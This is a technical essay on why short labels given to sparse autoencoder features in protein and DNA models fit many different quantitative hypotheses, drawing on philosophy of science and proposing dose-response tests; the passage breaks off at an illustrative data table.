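# Underdetermination of scientific claims by sparse autoencoder feature labels

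## Sparse autoencoder features and how they are labeled

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network from a few active units, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Each unit is called a feature. Researchers give features short labels, such as "binds kinase active site" or "tumor marker", and in biology they have started to use these labels as hypotheses. When a feature with a promising label fires on an uncharacterized protein, they have to decide whether to test that protein in the laboratory. But a short label usually contains no quantity, comparison or range of inputs, so many precise hypotheses fit it equally well while predicting different laboratory measurements. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about other observations.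 How many hypotheses fit a label depends on what a feature is and how people arrived at the label.

### From internal activity to features

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are in the chain. A protein language model takes in the chain as a string of letters, one per residue. Training hides some of the letters, and the model assigns a probability to each possible amino acid at every hidden position. In May, Biohub (2026), a research organization in California, announced the release of ESMC, a family of protein language models. ESMC was trained in this way on 2.8 billion sequences, according to Yoo's *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a slide deck on the preprint of the same name by Candido and colleagues.

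DNA models work much the same way with an alphabet of four letters, predicting either a hidden letter or the next one. A tissue-image model takes in a small tile from a photographed microscope slide. It is commonly trained to fill in hidden patches of the tile or to produce similar internal descriptions for two altered copies of it. These training tasks don't need words like "kinase" or "tumor", which people add afterward. A separate classifier can then turn the model's output into a prediction such as "tumor" or "normal".

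The model has many layers between input and prediction, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every position (a residue, a DNA letter or an image patch). At layer 60 of the largest ESMC model, the list has 2,560 numbers. Researchers learn little from examining these numbers, called neurons, one at a time. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, an earlier protein model. This version has 320 neurons per layer, and at most 46 in any layer clearly matched a known biological concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

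An SAE spreads the list over a much larger set of features and allows only a few of them to be active at once. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, give the standard form as two equations. The encoder turns the internal activity **x** into activations **z**, and the decoder turns the activations back into an approximation of **x**:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

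$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix has one row of weights per feature, the **b** terms are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. An activation is therefore a non-negative number that measures how strongly one feature responds at one position of one input. Each feature also has a column in the decoder matrix, and this column is the feature's direction in the model's internal space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results.

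Training pushes the rebuilt activity toward the original. Without a further constraint the SAE could use every feature a little, so designers have to force sparsity. Some add a penalty on the total activation, weighted by a number λ, so that the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

Other SAEs, including those for ESMC, use a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero.

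A toy example illustrates both. Suppose an internal list of three numbers is **x** = (3, 0.5, 2), and a dictionary has four features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions as its weights, with all constants at zero. The encoder then computes 3, 0.5, 2 and −0.2, and ReLU turns the −0.2 into 0. With k = 2, only the 3 and the 2 are kept, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2). Dropping the 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. Suppose instead that the top-k rule is replaced with a penalty of λ = 1 per unit of activation, and the activations are chosen to minimize the squared error plus the penalty, with the same four directions. The 0.5 is dropped again, but the penalty also shrinks the other two activations to 2.5 and 1.5. The size of an activation therefore depends partly on the sparsity rule,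 which matters when it is used as a measurement.

Researchers also choose the dictionary size. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, the overview of the released SAEs, lists dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features for a single layer, with k from 16 to 512. In a small dictionary, one feature might respond to all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. So the model does not contain a fixed list of features to be named. A feature can also still mix unrelated concepts, a problem that Liu and colleagues call semantic entanglement and try to reduce by using biological annotations in training.

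### The basic measures

To compare a feature with a label, an analyst has to choose a firing threshold, the activation above which the feature counts as on. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the structure predictor Boltz-2. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, tried thresholds in steps of 0.1, and kept the one that agreed best with the protein annotations. They reported the agreement on separate test data, which is good practice. But they fitted a separate threshold for each feature-concept pair, so the same feature can have one cutoff as a "transmembrane" feature and another as a "disulfide bond" feature.

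Once the threshold is set, precision is the share of a feature's firings that fall on instances of the labeled concept, and recall is the share of those instances on which the feature fires. Suppose a feature labeled "kinase active site" fires on 50 residues, 40 of which are in kinase active sites, and the test proteins contain 100 such residues. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.8, and its recall is 40/100 = 0.4. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.53 here. It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

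Fold enrichment is how many times more common a property is where the feature fires than in a stated background. If active-site residues make up 1% of all residues, the same feature has an enrichment of 80. Enrichment therefore depends heavily on the background. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that in some protein models up to 63% of the strongest attention links (the model's internal connections between positions) join residues that are close in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. For attention to functional binding sites, the figures are 51% and 4.8%. The enrichments are about 48-fold and 11-fold, and they differ mostly because the backgrounds do.

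All of these measures describe when a feature fires. To test what it does, the analyst ablates it, which means removing its contribution from the model's internal activity, and measures the change in output. Ideally, the analyst also ablates a control feature with a similar firing rate and strength.

### Matching features to a database

For protein models, labeling by database began with InterPLM. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of UniProt, records which residues of a protein form structures such as a binding site, a zinc finger or a disulfide bond. Simon and Zou took 433 such concepts, converted each feature's activations to on or off, and computed F1 scores for feature-concept pairs. A feature counted as matched if its F1 with some concept passed 0.5 on a validation set and again on held-out proteins. Up to 2,548 of the roughly 10,000 features in a layer passed, and together they covered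 up to 143 concepts. Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. These SAEs had hundreds of features for single amino acid types but none that matched a biological concept, so the matches reflect something that ESM-2 learned.

The meaning of a match is less clear, as one of Simon and Zou's own examples shows. Feature 7653 fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision on the 45 recombinases in the test set is perfect, but its recall is 0.011 because the annotated domain is hundreds of residues long and the feature skips nearly all of it. Simon and Zou reasonably thought that the standard score penalized such features too heavily, so they kept precision per residue but computed recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it. This raises recall to 1.0 and F1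 from about 0.02 to 1.0. The feature is then given the label of the whole domain, and a reader who has only the label cannot know that the feature fires on just two positions.

Features that behave differently can also get the same label. Three features in one cluster matched the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The feature that scored 0.998 is specific to those receptors, while the other two fire on beta barrels much more generally.

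On this route, the evidence for a label is the overlap between two yes-or-no maps, one showing where the feature fires above a threshold and the other showing where curators have annotated the concept. The comparison ignores activation strength beyond the threshold, along with the many things curators have not annotated. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features in InterPLM. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional motifs in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, held only about 350 motifs as of 2025. Migliorini and colleagues found that most of the features that best predicted how tightly a small molecule binds its protein fired on the small molecule, for which there were hardly any annotations, so they had to leave those features unlabeled. Missing annotations also distort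 the scores. When a feature fires on an unannotated residue, the calculation counts an error, even though the residue may belong to a real site that no curator has reached. Simon and Zou sensibly use such cases to propose missing annotations, but the score alone cannot distinguish a gap in the database from a mistake in the label.

### Inspection by a person

When the database has no annotation that matches a feature, a person can label it by inspecting examples. The analyst ranks inputs by their highest activation, colors each residue or image patch in the top few dozen by how strongly the feature responds there, and writes a phrase describing what the examples have in common. Simon and Zou built a public website for this kind of browsing, and Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, made visualization tools for features that had no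 known function. This work is slow and needs an expert. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* used an SAE to look for residues that keep small antibodies stable in heat, and reports that finding the biophysical meaning of a feature still relies heavily on manual analysis.

A person inspecting examples can draw on knowledge that no database field contains and notice a pattern that nobody has named. But the examples that activate a feature most strongly are an unrepresentative sample. Feature 0 in the ESMC dictionary, for instance, is active in about 4.6 million of the 208 million proteins in UniRef90, a large protein collection, so its top 100 proteins are about one in 46,000 of those that activate it. Analysts don't see weak and middling activations, where a label is most likely to fail, unless they sample them on purpose.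 The top examples also tend to resemble each other in several ways at once. Proteins that share a catalytic motif often share an ancestor and a fold too, and if every example has all three in common, an analyst cannot tell by inspection which one the feature tracks.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Nobody can carefully inspect 16,000 features by hand, so language models now write most of the descriptions. For each feature, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Swiss-Prot information on 40 proteins, including free text that their matching procedure could not use. They chose proteins with varying levels of activation, which is a better sample than the top examples alone, and asked which characteristics of the protein and its residues are associated with each level.

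The ESMC effort is larger. The SAE that Biohub studied most closely sits at layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model and has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each residue. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies the code, describes an automated pipeline that relates every feature to known biology from protein databases. According to Yoo, several GPT-5 agents receive the top-activating Swiss-Prot proteins along with functional annotations and secondary structure (the local folding of the chain). They propose a hypothesis, check it on data they have not yet used, and revise it over several rounds.

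The results are public in *ESMC SAE Features*, a table with one row per feature. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assign 1,189 of the 16,384 features (about 7%) to the catalytic function category. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096) and ligand-binding sites (2,984).

Feature 0 is one of the catalytic features. Its description centers on the Nudix box, a short acidic stretch that holds a magnesium ion in enzymes that split diphosphate bonds, and adds similar stretches in other enzymes. Feature 9 has a more mixed description, which starts with collagen repeats and adds membrane-crossing helices and stretches rich in proline and glycine. The feature is active in almost a quarter of UniRef90, but its category is "Repeat", so anyone who filters the table by category loses most of this detail.

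Some of the full descriptions contain numbers. Feature 7 peaks at every seventh residue along coiled coils, and feature 2 fires over blocks of roughly 15 to 50 residues. These numbers describe where along the chain a feature fires. A biochemist cannot use them to predict whether an enzyme with an activation of 10 works faster than one with an activation of 5, or by how much. Activations also have no unit, and their scale varies by feature. The highest value in UniRef90 is 7.8 for one feature and 50.7 for another. Biohub offers a rescaled version that divides each activation by its feature's maximum and gives more weight to rare features.

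Descriptions produced by this third route are limited by the examples they are based on. The ESMC agents worked from activations in Swiss-Prot, but the features fire across a far larger and less studied set of proteins. Biohub's table gives each description a threshold above which users can rely on it, and Biohub warns in the accompanying text that descriptions may miss the nuances of features with complex meaning or little activity in Swiss-Prot. A language model will also write a fluent description even when the examples share nothing. It would be hard to find a protein that clearly contradicts the description of feature 14, which covers a protein's main functional region and allows that region to be the core of a folded domain or a short motif in a disordered stretch, often near one end of the chain.

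### How researchers score a label

Researchers usually test a description by how well it predicts the feature's activations. A judge, now usually another language model, gets the description and a set of inputs and estimates how strongly the feature will fire on each. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the measured activations. Simon and Zou did this for 1,200 features, using Pearson's r to compare the predicted and measured maximum activation in each protein.

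A high r is evidence that the description separates inputs on which the feature fires from inputs on which it does not, but it is weak evidence about anything finer, such as how strongly the feature fires. For example, a feature might be silent on five test proteins and reach 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on five others. A judge who predicts 0 for the silent five and 8 for the rest scores r = 0.97 without distinguishing between the five nonzero activations. Pearson's r also ignores scale, so estimates of 1, 2 and 3 for activations of 10, 20 and 30 give r = 1.

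In an intruder test, a judge sees several inputs on which the feature fires strongly and one on which it does not, and picks the odd one out without having to estimate how strongly the feature fires. Success shows that the strong examples have something recognizable in common, but not that the label correctly describes it. In the simplest version of the test, the judge never sees the label.

Both scores depend on which inputs the tester chooses. When the comparison inputs are random proteins, "Nudix box" and "acidic site that binds magnesium" may score equally well as descriptions of feature 0, because few random proteins have either. A good score on inputs where a feature is known to fire also does not establish its sensitivity, meaning how often it fires on new inputs that fit the label.

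Success on a practical task does not necessarily support the labels. Hu and colleagues used the ESMC features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 subclasses and got 78.9% right, compared with 57.3% for a baseline that used three-letter fragments of the sequence. This is good evidence that the features carry information about enzyme function. But the classifier's only input was which features were active, so its accuracy would be the same even if all 16,384 descriptions were wrong.

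The interpretability company Goodfire is more careful than most about what it claims for its labels. Its *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds* page shows 24 directions from a dictionary fitted to layer 60 of ESMC, with a note at the top that the labels are "held-out co-occurrence, not causal claims".

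## How one label fits many quantitative hypotheses

### What a testable hypothesis contains

Goodfire's note warns readers off one misreading of a label, but they still have to find a correct reading. Suppose a biochemist wants to test "binds kinase active site" in the laboratory. (A kinase is an enzyme that moves a phosphate group from ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, to another molecule.) The label first has to become something like this:

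> Among uncharacterized bacterial proteins of 200 to 400 residues, those with a feature activation above 5 are at least three times as likely to bind ATP with a dissociation constant below 100 micromolar as those with zero activation.

The dissociation constant is the concentration of ATP at which half of the protein molecules hold one, so a lower value means tighter binding.

The sentence specifies a population of inputs (uncharacterized bacterial proteins of a certain length), a measured quantity (the dissociation constant), a comparison (proteins that don't activate the feature), a functional form (a step at an activation of 5) and a size (a factor of three). None of these comes from the label, so the biochemist has to choose all five. A colleague who chooses differently will run a different experiment and may get the opposite result from the same feature.

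The functional form is the easiest part of a quantitative hypothesis to overlook. If a feature's activation is 2 on a kinase that binds ATP with a dissociation constant of 1 millimolar, and 4 on a variant that binds ATP ten times as tightly, its activation on a third variant that binds ten times as tightly again depends on the functional form. It is 6 if every tenfold gain in affinity adds the same amount, 24 if activation is linear in affinity (1 divided by the dissociation constant), and about 4.4 if activation levels off the way the occupancy of a binding site does. All three curves fit the first two points exactly, and "activation increases with affinity" describes all of them.

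### Response, use and the world

The biochemist also has to decide what the hypothesis is about, because people read at least three different claims into a label. The response claim is that the feature fires on residues in kinase active sites. The use claim is that the model relies on the feature, for example when it predicts hidden amino acids near the site. The world claim is that an uncharacterized protein on which the feature fires is a kinase.

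Any of these can be true while the others are false. A feature may fire on active sites without affecting later layers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that in SAEs, too, strong enrichment only imperfectly predicts a feature's specific effect on the output.

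Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue that claims about the world need evidence from outside the model, because a model can predict its data well through computations unlike the process that produced the data. Kendiukhov (2026) gives an example in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. The SAE features of Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells, matched known pathways and protein interactions well. But when Kendiukhov compared the features with experiments that turned down individual genes, only 3 of 48 transcription factors (proteins that control the activity of other genes) produced a feature response specific to the genes they regulate. A control with several tissues raised this only to 5. In such a model, the label "targets of factor X" could correctly describe genes that tend to be active together and still be wrong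 about which gene controls which.

The scores that researchers usually report test only the response claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the evidence they require. If a description predicts when a feature activates on new text, they count this as evidence of an association. But researchers often make the much stronger claim that the feature corresponds to the concept in the description.

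### Six readings of a kinase label

Even the response claim is loose. A drug binds an active site, while a residue is part of one, so the wording of "binds kinase active site" leaves it unclear what does the binding. If the feature comes from a protein language model, it can respond only to the protein, because the model receives nothing else. That still leaves at least six readings:

- **Histidine.** In most protein kinases, the loop where phosphate transfer takes place contains the residues histidine, arginine and aspartate in a row, known as the HRD motif. The feature may respond to this histidine and nothing else.
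- **Fold.** The feature responds to the three-dimensional shape that protein kinases share, whether or not the protein is active.
- **Pocket.** It responds to any pocket that holds ATP or a similar nucleotide, in a kinase or elsewhere.
- **Competence.** It responds only to kinases that can actually transfer phosphate.
- **Affinity.** Its activation grows with how tightly a kinase binds ATP.
- **Family.** It responds to overall resemblance to a group of related sequences that was common in the training data, and the active site is merely where the resemblance is strongest.

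An ordinary active kinase fits all six hypotheses, so a high overlap with annotated kinase sites supports them about equally. Proteins that fit only some of the hypotheses can help distinguish them. HER3, a receptor on the surface of human cells, is a pseudokinase, which means it has the kinase fold but little or no activity. It keeps the histidine of the HRD motif and binds ATP, but has asparagine in place of the aspartate that the reaction needs. The bacterial DNA-repair protein RecA binds ATP but is not a kinase. Researchers can also disable a normal kinase by replacing that aspartate, or make variants of one kinase and measure how tightly each binds ATP.

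| Reading | HER3 (pseudokinase) | RecA (ATP binder, not a kinase) | Kinase without the HRD aspartate | Variants with known ATP affinities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine | Fires | Silent | No change | Flat |
| Fold | Fires | Silent | No change | Flat |
| Pocket | Fires | Fires | No change | Flat as long as ATP binds |
| Competence | Silent or very weak | Silent | Falls silent | Flat as long as the variants are active |
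| Affinity | Fires according to its ATP affinity | Silent | No change if ATP affinity is the same | Rises with affinity |
| Family | Fires | Silent | Almost no change | Flat, unless weak binders also resemble the family less |

The four tests single out the pocket, competence and affinity readings, but the other three rows are practically identical, so it is still unclear whether the feature tracks one residue, a whole fold or similarity to the kinase family. Testing two more kinds of protein would help separate these readings. Protein kinase A is a fully active kinase with tyrosine in place of the histidine, so the histidine reading predicts that the feature won't fire on it. Some bacterial enzymes that inactivate antibiotics have a kinase-like fold but very different sequences, so the fold reading predicts that the feature will fire on them, while the family reading predicts little or no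 firing.

The analyst could also look at where along the protein chain the feature fires, which a short label leaves out. Simon and Zou mapped three features from a cluster of kinase-binding-site features onto protein kinase A. One fired on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, and the other two fired on different regions near the loop. Each feature was also strongly active on the proteins that most activated the other two, so a test that recorded only which proteins activate them could easily have missed the difference.

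### Which kind of underdetermination this is

Philosophers have several accounts of why evidence fails to single out a hypothesis, and these accounts suggest different remedies. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis on its own. The physicist also relies on assumptions about the instruments and other parts of physics, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any statement if they change enough others.

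Suppose an analyst favors the fold reading, but the feature does not fire on protein kinase A. The reading may be wrong. But the firing threshold may also be too high, the SAE may have lost the relevant information when it reconstructed the model's activations, or the model may have failed to recognize this kinase. Blaming one of these other causes can be reasonable if the analyst can test that explanation. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet instead of giving up Newton's law of gravity, and they found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist, and Newton's theory was at fault. Astronomers could test both proposals by looking for the planet, and an analyst who blames the threshold can likewise check the feature's activation below it.

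Nelson Goodman described a different problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for every other emerald. Goodman argued that people rightly prefer "green" because they have long used it to make successful predictions.

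Features can behave much like grue. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 linked one of its features to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with known prophages. It fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. Anyone who had seen only the genomes where it fired cleanly could not have told whether the right label was "prophage" or "prophage in genomes like these". Goodman's answer doesn't help much here. The category "prophage" has served biologists very well, but Evo 2 learned from DNA letters, and nothing in its training favors categories for that reason.

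More recent philosophers distinguish rivals that further evidence could separate from rivals that no evidence could. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the worry that explanations of neural networks may be of the latter kind, like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. Further evidence could separate the six kinase readings, because they make different predictions about specific proteins, and running a model on a new sequence takes very little compute. Lawrence Sklar calls this transient underdetermination. Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

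Testing more inputs will therefore show much of what a feature responds to. It won't establish how the model uses the feature, because observing activations does not determine what removing the feature would do. It also won't establish whether the label's claim about the world is true, which requires laboratory experiments. Another remedy, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for methods such as SAEs, is to restrict the explanations an analyst may propose. For labels, a sensible restriction would be to accept only readings that include all five parts of a testable hypothesis.

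A list of rivals can also be incomplete, which is harder to fix. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), P. Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well as the ones they accepted. If an analyst eliminates five of six kinase readings, the remaining one is established only if the list left out no other reading that fits the evidence. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the best explanation of a model depends on the concepts an interpreter starts with. This is a handicap with proteins, where a model may track a regularity that biologists have never named.

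Automated labeling has this limitation too. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several hypotheses about a feature, tests them on 12 inputs that should activate it and 12 matched controls, and reports all of them if the evidence supports them about equally. This is better than reporting a single label, but the agent still compares only the hypotheses it has generated. It also classifies a feature with several equally good explanations as polysemantic, meaning that the feature mixes unrelated concepts, when a tie may only mean that the 24 inputs were not enough to distinguish the hypotheses.

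### What sparse autoencoders add to the problem

The argument so far applies to any short description. SAE labels have further problems, the first being that they are usually written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the same procedure for image models. The resulting labels can be too broad or too narrow. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a language-model feature whose public label was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it tracked one programming language, Dart. Another feature had been taken for a detector of third-person singular verbs, but its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mentions a protein feature whose description referred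 to a motif at one end of the chain, although the feature was also present at the other end.

The meaning of a label also depends on which other features the dictionary contains. In a larger dictionary, a kinase feature might split into one feature for kinases that modify tyrosine and another for kinases that modify serine or threonine. A labeler who sees only the top examples might call both "kinase active site", although each covers only part of what the original feature covered.

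A general feature can also persist but fail to activate on some examples that fit it, which researchers call absorption. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard case, a "starts with S" feature that skips particular words starting with S. Suppose the model represents "snake" as the sum of a direction for words that start with S and a direction for snakes. With one feature for each direction, the SAE needs two active features to represent "snake". If the snake feature points along the sum instead, the SAE needs only one, which sparsity training rewards. The "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "snake". Similarly, a kinase feature could fail to activate on a well-studied kinase that has its own feature, and an analyst could easily mistake this for evidence against the fold reading.

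Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for the reverse case, in which a general feature replaces the specific ones, and they calculate when this pays. Suppose *k* related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present at once, and each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus a direction of its own with length α. Let λ be the price of each active feature (rather than of each unit of activation, as in the penalty described earlier). Separate features rebuild the activity exactly and cost *k*λ. A single fruit feature costs only λ but leaves a squared error of *k*α². The single feature is therefore cheaper when

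$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

When α = 0.5, the crossover is at λ = 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.31 for five. A training setting can therefore determine whether the SAE has a "fruit" feature or an "apple" feature to label. Zhang and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on artificial data, and the SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

There is also evidence that features are more stable across dictionary sizes than this suggests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a close match in every larger one. Some general features faded as the dictionary grew, then came back at larger sizes. One was the feature for words starting with "a", which no longer faded when the smaller SAEs could use as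 many active features as the largest. Much of the splitting may therefore come from sparsity settings that are too strict. This is encouraging for large dictionaries with well-chosen settings, but the other 30% of directions did not persist across all larger dictionaries, and protein models may behave differently.

The features an SAE learns also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each feature of one SAE with its closest counterpart in another that differed only in the random seed. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the features were shared in SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in much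 larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B.

A good label doesn't reliably indicate that a feature will recur in a sparse autoencoder trained with a different random seed. One of Paulo and Belrose's features had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature fires. Its match from the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, features that recur in more seeds have better-scoring labels, but many features that appear in only one seed also have labels that score well.

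Seed dependence varies widely with the setup. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Some of the instability is an artifact of a dominant direction in the SAE's input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that removing this direction in five language models raised the sharing rates of the 50 most important features across seeds from 5–11% to 73–99.5%. For a small model of clinical records, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that 21% of features recurred across three seeds, and concludes that individual features should not be read as robust biomarkers.

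*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the most helpful explanation of the instability. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never recurred had little effect individually. Together they occupied a region of the model's internal space that was similar from run to run, but each SAE divided that region into different features.

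A feature that appears with only one seed can still lead a biochemist to a new kinase, which exists whether or not other seeds produce the feature. But such a feature is weak evidence that the model represents the labeled thing as a category, so it makes sense to train a few more SAEs with different seeds before basing an argument about the model on it.

### Labels as a source of hypotheses

One could object that labels don't need to be precise, because they are only used to suggest what to test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) develop this view in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They concede that SAEs do poorly when the researcher already knows the concept. In one evaluation with 113 text-classification tasks, for example, classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the model's own activity. But they argue that SAEs are valuable when the researcher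 does not yet know which concept matters.

The main example starts from news headlines with known levels of reader engagement. The researcher trains an SAE, picks the features that predict engagement, labels them, and inserts each label into the template "headlines that contain {concept} receive more engagement". The researcher then tests each hypothesis without the activations, by annotating the headlines for the concept directly and checking whether it is associated with engagement, so the test doesn't depend on how reliable the feature is. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives without an SAE.

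The argument is sound for headlines, and it makes seed dependence much less of a problem, since a lead is useful even if another SAE would have missed it. But the label specifies very little of the hypothesis. The template and the dataset supply the population, the measured quantity and the comparison. Peng, Movva and colleagues define a concept as a qualitative characteristic, so the functional form is presence or absence, and the effect size comes from the data. Annotation is also easy, since almost anyone can tell whether a headline is about a protest.

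With an uncharacterized protein, nearly all of this is missing. Finding out whether it has a kinase active site requires the costly experiment itself, so an error found "downstream" is found after the money has been spent. The biochemist also has to choose a reading before annotating anything, because HER3 is a positive example on the fold reading and a negative one on the competence reading. If the chosen reading fails, a determined supporter of the label can always move on to one of the five others. No risky prediction, meaning one that would probably fail if the hypothesis were false, therefore follows from the label alone.

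Some developers of biological tools are suitably modest about this. *Genome-Factory* (2025), which describes a software library for DNA models, presents its SAE module as a first step rather than a fully validated tool for biological discovery. The module also fits regressions between features and outside measurements, which brings it closer to the headline example. The procedure of Peng, Movva and colleagues should work with few changes where biologists have already measured a property, such as heat stability, in thousands of proteins. But a researcher with a single unknown protein and a promising label still has to write the hypothesis.

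## Relating activation strength to a measured quantity

Existing measurements can often supply the functional form and the size of the effect, two of the five parts of a testable hypothesis. For example, biochemists have published ATP affinities for many kinases and their variants, so an analyst can compare these with a feature's activations before anyone runs a new experiment. The comparison is like a dose-response curve in pharmacology, with the measured quantity as the dose and the activation as the response.

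### How the test works

The analyst first runs the model on a large pool of inputs and sorts the inputs into bands by the feature's activation, from zero to its maximum. Drawing a similar number of inputs from each band includes the weak and moderate activations that a list of top examples leaves out. It also makes strong activations much more common in the sample than in the pool, so the analyst must reweight the inputs before fitting activation as a function of the measured quantity.

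The quantity has to be independent of the model. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, compared features of ESM-2 with the local shape of the protein backbone, such as its curvature and twist. The shapes were predicted by AlphaFold, another neural network. They acknowledge that this could be circular, so they repeated the comparison on a small set of experimentally determined structures.

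The analyst then fits several curves. In a step, the activation jumps from one level to another at a cutoff. In a straight line, every unit of the quantity adds the same amount. For a response that levels off, the usual choice is the equation that the physiologist A. V. Hill introduced in 1910 to describe how hemoglobin binds oxygen:

$$a(q) = a_0 + (a_{\max} - a_0)\,\frac{q^n}{K^n + q^n}$$

Here *q* is the measured quantity and *a* is the activation. The baseline *a*₀ is the activation when *q* is zero, and *a*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling. *K* is the value of *q* at which the activation is halfway between *a*₀ and *a*ₘₐₓ, and *n* sets the steepness. With *n* = 1, the curve has the same shape as the curve for a binding site filling up. With a large *n*, it is close to a step at *K*, and with *n* = 1 and all measurements far below *K*, it is close to a straight line. Because the Hill equation can approximate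 both a step and a straight line, it should be preferred only if it predicts activations on inputs left out of the fit better than either of them does.

The following numbers are invented. They give the activation of a "binds kinase active site" feature on seven variants of one kinase, along with each variant's affinity, calculated as 1 divided by the dissociation constant in millimolar.

| Affinity | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
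|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

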